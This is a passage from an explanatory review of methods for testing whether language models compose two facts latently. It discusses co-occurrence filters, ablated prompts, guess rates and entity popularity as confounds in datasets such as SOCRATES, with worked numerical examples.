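| Country's calling code | 456 of 468 | 97.4% |
| Country's name in Spanish | 455 of 468 | 97.2% |
| Nobel literature laureate of the birth year | 620 of 708 | 87.6% |
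| Masters champion of the birth year | 589 of 725 | 81.2% |
| Country's name in Estonian | 301 of 468 | 64.3% |
| Country's name in Urdu | 96 of 468 | 20.5% |

Some of these matches are probably meaningless. A rounded latitude is a short number, and for almost any famous name, some document will contain both the name and that number, as part of a date, an age or a score. A document can mention a British actor and the number 54 without connecting the actor to Britain's latitude. The search only compares strings, so it can't tell these matches apart from real links.

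The country names show a different problem. Argentina has the same name in Spanish and English, so a page that gives an actor's nationality in English would count as a match, even though it contains only the first of the question's two facts. The Urdu name is in a different script, so such a page can't match it. The gap between 97.2 and 20.5 percent may therefore partly reflect how the names are spelled, although Dolma probably also contains much less Urdu than Spanish.

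But chance matches with numbers don't explain the high overall figure. Four of the 17 kinds of question have short numbers as answers: latitude, longitude, calling code and numeric country code. Of the 6,821 questions of other kinds, 5,582 (82 percent) still have a match. Yang and colleagues searched only one collection and didn't try every alias, so they probably missed some matches.

Chance matches are less of a problem for SOCRATES than for the audit, where they make the older dataset look more vulnerable than it is. In the SOCRATES filter, they remove questions that were safe to use, which makes the dataset smaller and less varied but doesn't cause the filter to keep questions that can be answered by a shortcut. For example, because "Bear" is an alias for Jack Nicklaus, a document that mentions a person and a bear would be enough to exclude a question linking that person to Nicklaus.

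### Checking the filter

The proxy corpus may not contain everything a model has read, so Yang and colleagues checked the filter in two further ways. They first used Google Search to look for pages containing both the name and the answer across roughly 400 billion indexed documents. They checked only questions whose bridge entity is a country, where models did best and hidden shortcuts would have mattered most. After they removed every question with a match, latent composability fell by a relative 3 percent on average, which would take a score of 80 percent down to about 77.6 percent.

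If the models had relied mainly on pages missing from the proxy corpus, their scores should have fallen much further. But the extra filter removed so many questions that only five models still had at least 30 usable cases. With 30 cases, a single answer changes the score by more than 3 percentage points, so the check could easily miss a modest effect. The five models also answered overlapping sets of questions, so averaging their results adds less information than five separate samples would.

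The second check used OLMo 7B, whose developers published its training text in the order the model received it. Yang and colleagues could therefore search the actual training sequences, the blocks of text a model processes at one time. They selected questions whose head and answer entities never appeared in the same sequence. They then tested 557 saved versions of the model from different stages of training and excluded any question that was guessable or unusable at any stage.

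OLMo got both single hops right at some point for 110 questions. For 13 of these, or 11.8 percent, it also got the two-hop question right at some point. In 12 of the 13 cases, it did so only after learning both facts, as we would expect if it was combining them. Yang and colleagues regard these cases as direct evidence that a model can learn to compose facts from ordinary training, though they consider the sample too small for quantitative analysis.

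The order in which OLMo learned to answer is useful evidence, but weaker than 12 out of 13 might suggest. If the model learned both facts early in training, most of the saved versions would come later, so a lucky two-hop answer would probably come later too. Counting a question as answered if the model gets it right at any point also gives the model hundreds of chances per question. Excluding guessable cases reduces this problem, but a model can still occasionally produce the right name by luck.

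### Shared pages without a shortcut

A question can fail the document search even if the model answers it by composition. Famous people appear on millions of pages alongside many other names, and a model may know the relevant facts well enough to combine them without using those pages. The 85.3 percent figure is therefore the share of Compositional Celebrities questions where Yang and colleagues could not rule out a shortcut, and models may have used one on fewer of them.

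The SOCRATES filter drops a question if the head entity and the answer appear together in even one document, but one document is unlikely to create a strong link if the head entity appears just as often with other possible answers. Elazar and colleagues avoided this problem by checking which object appears most often with the subject.

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) use a similar definition in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*. They say a subject and object have statistical co-occurrence only if the subject appears with that object more often than with any competing one. To test whether this matters for learning, they trained models on 20 pairs of invented facts. In one pair, Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion.

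The training text had two versions. One stated each fact directly, so the two names in it appeared together more often than any alternative pairing. The other gave several cities different colours and then stated the colour of the country's capital. The country therefore appeared with the wrong cities as often as with the right one, and the model had to use the colour to work out which city was the capital.

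| Model | Training text | Simple questions | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Direct | 100% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Indirect | 100% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Direct | 100% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Indirect | 97.5% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 7B | Direct | 100% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 7B | Indirect | 95.0% | 81.2% |

Both versions put the right names in the same passage, but the models learned very different things from them. Finding two names together is therefore weak evidence of how a model will use them. Models that learned from the direct version gave the capital almost as readily when the prompt said what the capital was *not* as when it said what the capital was, so they had learned that the words go together but had largely missed how they are related.

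These results also weaken the single-hop check. The models trained on the direct text answered every simple question correctly, so they would have passed the check, and their two-hop errors would have counted as failed composition. Zhang and colleagues think these models had never properly learned the facts. However, the other models had to match a city's colour to the capital's in the indirect text, which may also have given them practice in combining statements. Some of their advantage on two-hop questions could come from that practice rather than from better knowledge of the facts.

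### Shortcuts that the search misses

A question can also pass the search even though the model saw the two names together in training. Developers may use licensed books, private data or web pages that aren't in any of the six public collections. The search also depends on the list of aliases, so it won't connect the names if a page uses a nickname that Wikidata lacks, or refers to a person only as "she" when her name appears only in a separate document.

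Synthetic training data could cause a similar problem if a developer used a knowledge graph to generate text that directly states the answers to two-hop questions. Yang and colleagues say they can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely for the models they tested, because those models did poorly on most questions without written reasoning but well with it. Models that had memorized the combined facts should have done well both ways.

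This argument applies to the models that Yang and colleagues tested in 2024. Their dataset, SOCRATES, has been available for download since then, and each entry includes both the head entity and the accepted answers. A newer model may therefore have seen the head and answer entities together in SOCRATES, even if no other document contains both. They replaced the head entities in their paper's examples to avoid leaking them, but that doesn't keep the dataset out of later training data.

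### Several documents in one training sequence

Yang and colleagues assume in their search that each training sequence comes from a single document, which they describe as the standard approach. If so, two names that never share a document can't share a sequence either, and the search is stricter than it needs to be. But Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) say in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* that developers normally pack several documents into each sequence, because this wastes less computation than padding short ones. If they are right, a model could see the head entity in one document and the answer in the next, within the same sequence.

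Packing several documents into one training sequence makes no difference if the developer blocks attention between them, which stops the model from using one document to predict text in another. If the developer allows attention between documents, random packing could put the two names in the same sequence, but it is unlikely to create a useful shortcut. Suppose the head entity appears in 100 documents, each packed with three others chosen at random, and the answer appears in one document in 10,000. The expected number of chance pairings is then 300 / 10,000, or 0.03. A very common answer would appear more often, but equally often alongside other head entities. The model might learn to favour that answer in general, but random packing would give it no evidence linking the answer to one particular name.

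Packing related documents together is a more serious problem. If a developer groups pages by topic, the page about a university might repeatedly appear next to one that contains the answer to a question about it. Prato and colleagues tested this kind of packing with Wikipedia articles from two multi-hop datasets. They drew the articles for each sequence from one question's list of relevant articles and distractors. Llama 3.2 3B answered 56.7 percent of the HotpotQA questions correctly with one article per sequence and 66.9 percent with four.

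Packing articles together beat training on single articles only when the models could attend across documents and the researchers regrouped the articles in each round of training. This suggests that the models benefit from seeing related articles in different combinations. But the experiment doesn't show that they learned a shortcut. The models wrote out the relevant articles before answering, so they weren't reasoning latently, and packing also made them recall those articles more accurately. For Llama 3.2 3B on HotpotQA, packing four articles per sequence cut the share of correctly named articles with wrong content from 31 to 21 percent.

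Packing doesn't affect the OLMo check, because Yang and colleagues searched the training sequences, including those with several documents. For models with undisclosed training data, the document search still rules out the most obvious source of the shortcut, but it can't show which documents the developer packed into the same sequence.

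## Could the model guess the answer from part of the question?

Even if a model has never seen the head entity and the answer in the same document, it may be able to guess the answer from part of the question. Suppose someone asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The United States has hosted them most often, so a model could answer correctly by ignoring the actress and naming the most frequent host.

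In the relation-object shortcut, the model gives the answer that usually follows the question's wording, whoever the question is about. Researchers test for this by removing part of the question and checking whether the model still answers correctly.

### Partial input in reading questions

Researchers first used such tests on datasets that supply the relevant text. Each question in HotpotQA comes with two paragraphs containing the facts it is meant to combine and eight distractor paragraphs. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT model that read each paragraph separately, so it couldn't combine facts from two paragraphs. The model still scored 67 out of 100 on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. The best system in their comparison scored just under 70.

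One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer, "pygmy chimpanzee", without learning anything about the reserve.

Min and colleagues also tested people on 200 questions with a bridge entity, hiding one of the two relevant paragraphs. These readers scored 82, while a different group who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87. When the researchers examined 100 such questions by hand, only 27 required both hops. Another 35 had distractors that were too weak, usually because they offered no other candidate of the right kind, and 26 contained more information than a reader needed. The BERT model scored 52 even when it saw only about five words of each question.

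Harder distractors helped less than expected. When Min and colleagues chose paragraphs likely to mislead the model, its score fell from 67 to 47, but recovered to 60 after they trained the model on paragraphs chosen the same way.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) also filtered the questions in *MuSiQue*. They built multi-hop questions from single-hop ones, such as "Who was the first President of Namibia?" and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" They then masked the bridge entity in the second question, leaving "Who succeeded ...?" A trained model received this masked question with the relevant paragraph and nine distractors. If the model still found the answer, they dropped the pair.

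Only 26.5 percent of the second questions passed this filter. A model that could use only one paragraph scored 32 on the finished dataset and 65 on HotpotQA. It scored 59 on a version built without the filter, so the filter probably accounts for most of the difference from HotpotQA.

Trivedi and colleagues also show why guessing matters more for longer chains. If a model gets each hop right independently with probability p, it works through k hops correctly with probability p^k. If it instead skips the earlier hops and guesses the last one, it succeeds with probability r, which doesn't depend on k. When p is 0.8 and r is 0.5, working through the hops succeeds 64 percent of the time for two hops but only 41 percent for four, so guessing is better for the longer chain.

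Recent models can often answer these questions even when some of the evidence is missing. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took questions that three current models had answered correctly and removed the text for one hop at a time. On average, this prevented a correct answer in only 27.4 percent of tests on MuSiQue and 16.6 percent on HotpotQA. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text hardly affected accuracy.

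These figures don't measure guessing alone, because a model may recall the missing fact from memory. Tao and colleagues list recall, surface cues and other evidence in the text as ways to answer without following the intended chain. They rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with new entity names and added complete chains leading to wrong answers. After these changes, removing one hop's text prevented a correct answer in 94.4 percent of tests. They changed several things at once, so this result doesn't show how much of the original problem was due to recall.

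In a test of latent reasoning, the model is supposed to recall both facts, so recall is not a shortcut. The question comes with no paragraphs to remove, so researchers remove parts of the question itself.

### Ablated prompts

An ablated prompt is a two-hop query without its head entity or its first relation. Biran and colleagues use both kinds to filter their 82,020 queries. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the two ablated prompts are:

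- without e1: "The spouse of the performer is"
- without r1: "The spouse of Imagine is"

If a model answers "Yoko Ono" to either prompt, Biran and colleagues drop the query for that model. They use greedy decoding, so they see only the model's preferred answer. The filter leaves a different set of queries for each model:

| Model | Queries left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70,625 | 13.9% |
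| Llama 2 13B | 70,972 | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71,569 | 12.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70,334 | 14.2% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 73,058 | 10.9% |
| Pythia 12B | 74,056 | 9.7% |

These are shares of all queries, including those the model gets wrong with the full prompt, so guesses may make up a larger share of its correct answers. Suppose a model answers 16,000 of the 82,020 queries correctly from the full prompt and 11,000 from an ablated one. If nearly all of the 11,000 are among the 16,000, about two thirds of its correct answers could be guesses.

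The prompt without the head entity tests for the relation-object shortcut. Nothing in "The spouse of the performer is" points to John Lennon, so a model that answers "Yoko Ono" is probably just naming a famous spouse. Biran and colleagues use the prompt without the first relation to find cases where the head entity and the answer are strongly associated. This prompt therefore tests for the subject-object shortcut, as the document search does, but researchers can use it without knowing what text the model was trained on.

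However, a model can also answer the second prompt by composition. It might fill in the missing relation by treating "The spouse of Imagine" as a garbled question about the singer's wife, then recall that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife. The filter would remove this query even though the model combined two facts, which is what the researchers wanted to study.

The filter can also miss guesses. A model might continue the odd prompt "The spouse of the performer is" with "also a musician" instead of a name, but still guess a famous spouse when given the full query. It might also rank the right answer second in the ablated prompt, and a slight clue from the song title could then move that answer into first place.

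Yang and colleagues also use ablated prompts to find guessable cases in SOCRATES. For the Olympics question, removing the head entity leaves a question about the host in an unnamed person's birth year. Removing the relation leaves Johansson and the Olympics but no mention of her birth.

### Names that give away the answer

A model can also guess from how a name sounds, on single-fact questions as well as two-hop ones. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, by Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may be recalling Lindgren's birthplace, or it may be guessing Sweden because the name sounds Swedish.

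Saynova and colleagues built separate sets of examples for exact recall, recall based on heuristics, and guesswork. They found that a model's middle layers were important for exact recall, while its late layers were critical for heuristics and guesswork. The same correct answer can therefore come from different internal processes, and a single-hop check can't show which one the model used.

*E-BERT* (2019) presented evidence that BERT sometimes relied on the form of a name when it answered questions from LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts. For example, BERT might predict that a person with an Italian-sounding name speaks Italian. The paper also introduced LAMA-UHN ("unhelpful names"), a version of LAMA that leaves out questions where the name is too helpful.

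*A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists scores on both versions for six models of that period. Every model did worse without the helpful names. Scores fell by 44 to 55 percent of their original value on one part of the dataset and by 21 to 33 percent on another. The deleted questions could also have been easier for other reasons, so names may not explain the whole drop. But the drop is large enough that researchers can't ignore names when they check what a model knows.

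If a two-hop question asks for the capital of the country where the University of Washington is located, a model can guess the United States from the university's name and then recall Washington, D.C. It still uses the first step's result in the second, so in one sense it has composed. But the test is meant to show whether the model can combine two facts it knows, and here it only guessed the first.

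SOCRATES removes some of these cases with a substring filter, which drops a question when one entity's name contains another's. For example, the filter would drop a question that starts from the National University of Singapore and has Singapore as its bridge entity, because the model could copy "Singapore" from the question.

The substring filter doesn't catch the University of Washington, because "United States" is not part of its name. For such names, Yang and colleagues rely on the guessing test described earlier, which uses two small models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

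Requiring both models to fail probably removes some names that contain no clue, because a model can give the right country from memory. For example, a model that has learned where Cornell University is will answer "the United States", even though the name doesn't reveal the country. The test may therefore remove well-known universities more often than obscure ones. It can also miss weak clues. If a name suggests only that a university is somewhere in Scandinavia, both models might choose the wrong country, but another model would have a good chance of guessing the right one.

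The Scarlett Johansson question shows why SOCRATES also needs its rules for particular combinations of relations. The question's entities are Scarlett Johansson, 1984 and the United States. No name contains another, so the question passes the substring filter. The test that asks models to guess a country from a name doesn't catch it either, because the bridge entity is a year. The rule against host countries that are also the person's country of birth does exclude it.

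The same question about Fernando Torres, a Spanish footballer also born in 1984, would pass the rule. A model that named his country would answer "Spain" and be wrong. A model could still get the right answer by naming the most frequent host, so researchers would also need the ablated prompts.

### Removing only the correct guesses

SOCRATES removes a guessable case only if the model answered the full question correctly. If the model can answer from an ablated prompt but gets the full question wrong, the case stays in the dataset and counts as a failure. This makes the model's composition rate look lower than it is.

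Suppose that a model knows both facts in 100 cases, and that it can guess the answer from an ablated prompt in 20 of them. It composes in half of the other 80, which gives 40 correct answers. Of the 20 guessable questions, it answers 15 correctly in full and gets 5 wrong. The score then depends on which cases the researchers remove:

| Cases removed | Correct answers left | Cases left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
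| None | 55 | 100 | 55% |
| The 15 guessable cases answered correctly | 40 | 85 | 47% |
| All 20 guessable cases | 40 | 80 | 50% |

The SOCRATES rule gives 47 percent, although the model composes in 50 percent of the cases where it can't guess. The five remaining failures are real, since the model knew both facts and still answered wrongly. The score is too low because it includes these failures but none of the successes on the other guessable questions.

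More generally, let N be the number of known cases, G the number that are guessable, and g the number of guessable cases that the model answers correctly in full. If the model composes in a share c of the other cases, then:

score = c × (N − G) / (N − g)

The score equals c only if the model answers every guessable question correctly in full, so that g = G. In the example, the rule multiplies c by 80/85, lowering the score by about 6 percent of its value. A model that composes 10 percent of the time would score 9.4 percent, so the rule can't explain a very low score.

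The rule can matter more when researchers compare models. Suppose a second model also composes in 40 of the 80 other cases but answers only 5 of the 20 guessable questions correctly in full. The researchers would remove 5 cases and count the other 15 as failures, giving a score of 40 out of 95, or 42 percent. The two models' scores would differ by 5 percentage points even though the models compose equally often when they can't guess.

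Removing all the guessable cases avoids this bias. Biran and colleagues do this by dropping a query whenever the model answers an ablated prompt correctly, whether or not it gets the full query right. Researchers who use SOCRATES could do the same by also running the ablated prompts for the queries the model gets wrong.

Removing the 20 guessable questions may still give a slightly wrong estimate of how often the model composes across all 100 cases, because the model may compose more often on guessable questions. For example, if 14 of the 15 correct answers to guessable questions came from composition and one from a guess, the true rate would be 54 out of 100, and the estimate would be 4 points too low. Ablated prompts can't determine how many of those answers were guesses, because they show only whether the model could have guessed.

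### Making questions hard to guess

Another approach is to choose questions whose answers a model is unlikely to guess. These questions have many possible answers, and no single answer is correct much more often than the others. Redwood Research, for example, uses question templates with low guess rates.

A simple estimate of the guess rate for a type of question is how often its most common answer is right. There were 14 Summer Olympics from 1948 to 2000, and the United States and Australia each hosted two. If a dataset's birth years were spread evenly across those Olympic years, a model that always answered "the United States" would be right 14 percent of the time.

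The winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature is much harder to guess. The Swedish Academy awarded a prize for each of the 56 years from 1944 to 1999, and no writer has won twice. If the birth years were spread evenly over that period, a model that always named the same writer would be right less than 2 percent of the time.

Suppose that a model guesses whenever it fails to compose, and that its guesses are right with probability g. If it composes in a share c of cases, its accuracy a will be:

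a = c + (1 − c) × g

Solving for c gives:

c = (a − g) / (1 − g)

If the model answers 40 percent of the questions correctly, the estimated composition rate is about 30 percent when the guess rate g is 14 percent, but 39 percent when g is 2 percent. When the guess rate is low, accuracy is close to the estimated composition rate, and researchers don't have to decide which correct answers were guesses.

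Leaving out questions that are easy to guess limits the facts that researchers can use. A question about someone's home continent has at most seven possible answers, and questions about countries or languages often have a few very common ones. A dataset without such questions may give a clear result for years and prizes but reveal little about other kinds of facts.

A model may be able to guess answers from names even when the dataset has a wide range of answers. Suppose a dataset asks for the capitals of people's home countries and includes equal numbers of people from 50 countries. Always giving the same capital would be right only 2 percent of the time, but a model that associates Japanese names with Tokyo and Italian names with Rome could do much better. Researchers can check for this with ablated prompts, which leave out part of the question. If a model answers these correctly much more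 often than the guess rate, they probably still contain clues.

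## Do models fail because the entities are obscure?

A two-hop question can pass every check for shortcuts and still be hard because the people and places in it are obscure. Popularity, or how often an entity or fact comes up in text or searches, makes two-hop scores difficult to compare. Models know more about popular entities and recall those facts more reliably, which should help them compose. But popular names also appear in more documents, so the head entity and the answer are more likely to appear together in one, which can give the model a shortcut. A higher score on questions about famous people could therefore come from better recall or from shortcuts.

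### Measuring popularity

The most common measure of an entity's obscurity is how many people view its Wikipedia page. *SpanUQ* (2026), a method for estimating how uncertain each part of a model's output is, counts an entity as "head" if its page has more than 100,000 views a month and as "tail" if it has fewer than 10,000. In the biographies used to train it, models' text about tail entities was about three times as uncertain as their text about head entities.

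Researchers also use knowledge graphs to measure how obscure an entity is. *Beyond Questions* (2026) ranks entities by how many statements Wikidata holds about them, and *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines page views with several other counts, including the number of neighbours an entity has in the graph and the length of its Wikipedia page.

Corpus counts show how many training documents mention an entity or a pair of entities. They more closely reflect what a model has read, but they take much more work to produce. Kandpal and his colleagues, whose study is discussed below, needed about three weeks on a 128-core machine to identify the entities in 2.1 terabytes of text. Searching for the name as a string is easier but less complete. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing entities through training text, found more relevant passages than a search for the standard name did for all but the most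 popular 0.3 percent of Wikipedia entities.

### The evidence from single facts

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 single-fact questions about entities of widely varying popularity. GPT-3 answered 35 percent of them correctly, and the smaller GPT-NeoX 20B answered 25 percent. On the 4,000 least popular questions, the scores were 19 and 16 percent, so most of GPT-3's advantage came from popular entities. Popularity had no clear effect on accuracy for questions about an entity's country, probably because models could guess the answer from clues such as the name.

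Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the entity in a question and the answer. The largest BLOOM model's accuracy rose from 25 percent on questions with about ten such documents to more than 55 percent on those with about 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, they removed them for some questions and trained another model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents, but was poor with or without the documents on questions that had lost only a few.

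Later work suggests that newer models have stored most rare facts but have trouble recalling them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as stored if the model can supply it after reading the part of the article that leads up to it. It counts a fact as recalled if the model can correctly answer four questions about it without that text, two asking for the object and two for the subject. The model answers each question eight times and must be right in more than half of the answers that the grader could mark as right or wrong.

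The table shows their results for Gemini 3 Pro on facts from the most and least viewed fifths of the pages. "Thinking" means the model reasons before it answers.

| | Most viewed | Least viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without thinking, if stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled with thinking, if stored | 95.9% | 83.4% |

If these rates applied independently to both facts in a two-hop question, the model would recall both without thinking in about 72 percent of cases for popular facts and 40 percent for rare ones. The true rates are probably higher, because a two-hop question needs each fact in only one direction. But the difference between popular and rare facts is large enough to affect composition scores, especially when researchers check each hop only once.

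Thinking also helped the model answer questions that required only one fact, and it helped more with rare facts than with popular ones. So when a chain of thought improves a two-hop score, part of the gain may come from better recall.

The effect of popularity varies between models. In *Beyond Questions*, DeepSeek V3.2 reproduced 35 percent of the facts about an entity in the least popular group and 47 percent in the most popular group. Llama 4 Scout reproduced about 9 percent in every group. A fact familiar to one model may therefore be obscure to another, even if its popularity score is high.

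### Entities and facts

A two-hop question involves three entities and two facts, and the popularity of each can affect the score differently.

| What is popular | What it could affect |
|---|---|
| Head entity (e1) | Whether the model knows the first fact, and whether the head entity shares documents with the answer |
| Bridge entity (e2) | Whether the model knows the second fact, which is about this entity |
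| Answer entity (e3) | Whether the model can guess the answer, and whether the answer shares documents with the head entity |
| First fact (e1 and e2 together) | Whether the model can get from the head entity to the bridge |
| Second fact (e2 and e3 together) | Whether the model can get from the bridge to the answer |

An entity can be much more popular than a fact about it. The year 1984 appears in a huge number of documents, but few of them mention that Jaroslav Seifert won the Nobel Prize in Literature that year. Nearly all SOCRATES questions have a year as the bridge entity, so the bridge entity's popularity shows little about how hard they are. Kandpal and colleagues found a similar limit for questions about single facts. When a question's entity and its answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning just one of them no longer predicted accuracy.

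Applying the same popularity threshold to all three entities can also be misleading. In the dataset behind *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), head entities are often people or creative works, while bridge entities are often organisations or places. A threshold of 10,000 page views could exclude many novels but hardly any countries, so researchers should compare popularity within each type of entity.

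### Does the filter select obscure questions?

The co-occurrence filter, which drops a question if any document mentions both the head entity and the answer, can remove popular pairs even when nothing connects them. Suppose that two unrelated names each appear in 100,000 of the 4.8 billion documents that Yang and colleagues searched. If the names are scattered at random, the expected number of shared documents is:

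100,000 × 100,000 / 4.8 billion ≈ 2.1

The pair then has only about a 12 percent chance of sharing no document and so passing the filter. If each name appears in 10,000 documents instead, the chance is about 98 percent. Famous names often appear together in lists and news reports, so popular pairs probably pass even less often than they would if names were scattered at random.

A lower score on filtered questions may therefore reflect weaker recall as well as fewer shortcuts. Yang and colleagues matched the kinds of relations when they compared SOCRATES with unfiltered questions, but they don't describe matching the popularity of the entities or facts.

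To guard against very obscure facts, they require the two entities in each fact to appear together in Dolma at least once. But a single shared document is weak evidence that a model could have learned the fact.

A document can mention both entities without stating the fact that connects them. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 documents that each contained a question's entity and its answer, and only 33 percent had enough information to answer the question. If a two-hop question had one matching document for each fact, and each document had an independent one-in-three chance of stating its fact, the text would contain both facts only 11 percent of the time. Matches with years may be even less reliable, because a page could mention an actress and 1984 when discussing one of her films.

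A model may not learn the fact even from a document that states it. In the OLMo example that Yang and colleagues show in detail, the model answered the single-hop queries correctly only after it had seen each pair of entities together many times. The safeguard also treats a pair with one shared document the same as a pair with 10,000, although a model would probably recall the second pair much more reliably.

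The single-hop check gives better protection by removing most cases of missing knowledge, but it doesn't make the remaining facts equally easy to recall. Choosing famous entities, as Yang and colleagues did for their earlier dataset, TwoHopFact, has the same limitation, because a famous person's birthplace can still be obscure.

### Testing more familiar facts

Redwood Research tested the effect of familiarity by comparing its usual two-hop questions with a subset about facts that seemed more familiar. Both models in the table answered without written reasoning, after filler tokens consisting of the numbers 1 to 300.

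| Model | Usual questions | More familiar facts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 31% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 53% |

Opus 4 improved by 21 percentage points, as we would expect if weak recall had caused many of its failures, but Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse. Redwood Research suggests, with low confidence, that this is because Gemini 3 Pro is much better at recalling facts about award winners, which feature in many of the usual questions. It thinks a less likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro responds inconsistently in general, since changing the set of facts also changed the worked examples in the prompt.

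The gap between the two models fell from 29 points to 1, so much of Gemini 3 Pro's advantage on the usual questions may come from better recall of less familiar facts rather than better composition. But Redwood Research chose the familiar facts by judgement instead of measuring their popularity, and the subset may also have had a different mix of question types. The comparison shows that the choice of facts can change a score considerably, but it can't isolate the effect of popularity.

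### When familiar facts still don't combine

Obscurity can't explain every failure. The small models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* failed many two-hop chains about entities as famous as the Eiffel Tower and the Mona Lisa, even though the models had learned nearly all the facts involved.

Controlled training experiments suggest that it also matters whether a model has seen facts used in combination. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the training text also included combined facts, such as a friend's birthday without the friend's name. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions about three quarters of this group and tested them on everyone else.

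In one of these experiments, a Llama-style model correctly answered 98 percent of single-fact questions about the remaining quarter of the group and 99 percent about people who had never appeared in combined facts. On two-hop questions, it scored 77 percent for the first set and 1 percent for the second. Its single-fact accuracy was nearly the same for both sets, so weak knowledge can't explain the difference.

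The 77 percent figure is weaker evidence of composition because the training text may already have stated some of the combined facts. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

The two facts may also need different kinds of exposure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small model from scratch on artificial facts. It memorized all of them, but it could answer a new two-hop question only if it had seen the second fact used as the second step of another two-hop question. The first fact could be one it had seen only on its own, although the model took longer to learn to use such facts.

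Models need more training questions when they have to combine more relations. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2 on facts about 500 invented people linked by 20 relations. After training on 20,000 two-hop questions, the model answered new ones almost perfectly without writing out its reasoning. It needed about ten times as many training questions for three hops and 100 times as many for four.

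To find out why, Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps of the four-hop questions. The model learned this version from the original 20,000 questions, even though each question still combined four facts. The difficulty therefore came mainly from the number of possible combinations of relations, not the number of facts in each question.

These experiments used small models and artificial data, so their numbers don't apply to large models trained on ordinary text. But the results suggest that two questions can differ in difficulty even if their facts are equally familiar, because a model may have been trained more on one combination of relations. Yang and colleagues suggest this as one reason models did best when the bridge entity was a country, since training text may often combine facts about countries. They describe this as an untested hypothesis.

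### Controlling for popularity

To separate the effects of shortcuts and obscurity, researchers can match each filtered question with an unfiltered one that has the same relations and a similar corpus count for each fact. If the model's training data is undisclosed, counts from public text are probably still a reasonable guide to which facts are rare in it. Kandpal and colleagues found that counts from five public text collections ranked facts very similarly, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

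Matching is only possible where the two sets overlap. If few popular pairs pass the filter, most popular unfiltered questions will have no match, and the result will mainly apply to less popular pairs.

The researchers should also check that the model recalls each hop reliably. They could adapt Calderon and colleagues' test by asking each single-hop query several times in more than one wording and keeping only the facts that the model usually gets right in every wording. This addresses unstable recall more directly than matching by popularity, because it measures each model's recall instead of predicting it from page views or corpus counts.

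Another option is to divide the questions into groups by popularity and report results for each group separately. The group boundaries should be the same for every model. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) did this when testing a training method on PopQA. Averaged over six models, accuracy rose by 7.0 percentage points for the least popular quarter of questions, then by 5.2, 7.6 and 12.3 points for the other three. An overall average would not have shown these differences.

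Pooling different types of questions can even reverse a result. *Regime-Conditional Retrieval* (2026) examined search systems that look for the passage containing the second fact of a two-hop question. On one dataset, searching with the question seemed to work much better than searching with the bridge entity. But the advantage came entirely from questions that compare two things, which made up 48 percent of the dataset. On compositional questions, searching with the bridge entity worked better.

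The same problem could affect a comparison between filtered and unfiltered two-hop questions. In this invented example, a model knows both facts for 1,000 questions in each set. Each cell shows how many questions the model answers correctly.

| | Unfiltered questions | Filtered questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Popular facts** | 320 of 800 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| **Rare facts** | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
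| **All facts** | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

Overall, the model scores 18 percentage points lower on the filtered questions than on the unfiltered ones. The whole gap arises because 80 percent of the filtered questions involve rare facts, compared with 20 percent of the unfiltered ones. For facts of similar popularity, the filter makes no difference, so the gap is not an effect of removing shortcuts.

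If the model had instead answered 50 percent of the unfiltered popular questions correctly and 40 percent of the filtered ones, the remaining 10-point gap would be better evidence of shortcuts. Researchers would still need to check that the popularity groups were narrow enough, because the unfiltered questions in the popular group could still involve more familiar facts than the filtered ones.

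## How much do these checks change the estimate?

The most direct evidence comes from the SOCRATES dataset. Yang and colleagues tested 41 models released in 2024 or earlier on it and compared the results with those on an unfiltered version with nearly the same mix of question types. Latent composability was about a third as high with the filtered data and procedure.

The comparison doesn't show that two thirds of the correct answers on the unfiltered questions came from shortcuts. The two versions may also differ in how familiar their facts are, because the document search tends to remove popular pairs. Some of the answers counted as correct in the unfiltered version are unusable cases rather than shortcuts, such as those in which the model stated the bridge entity first.

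### Several checks at once

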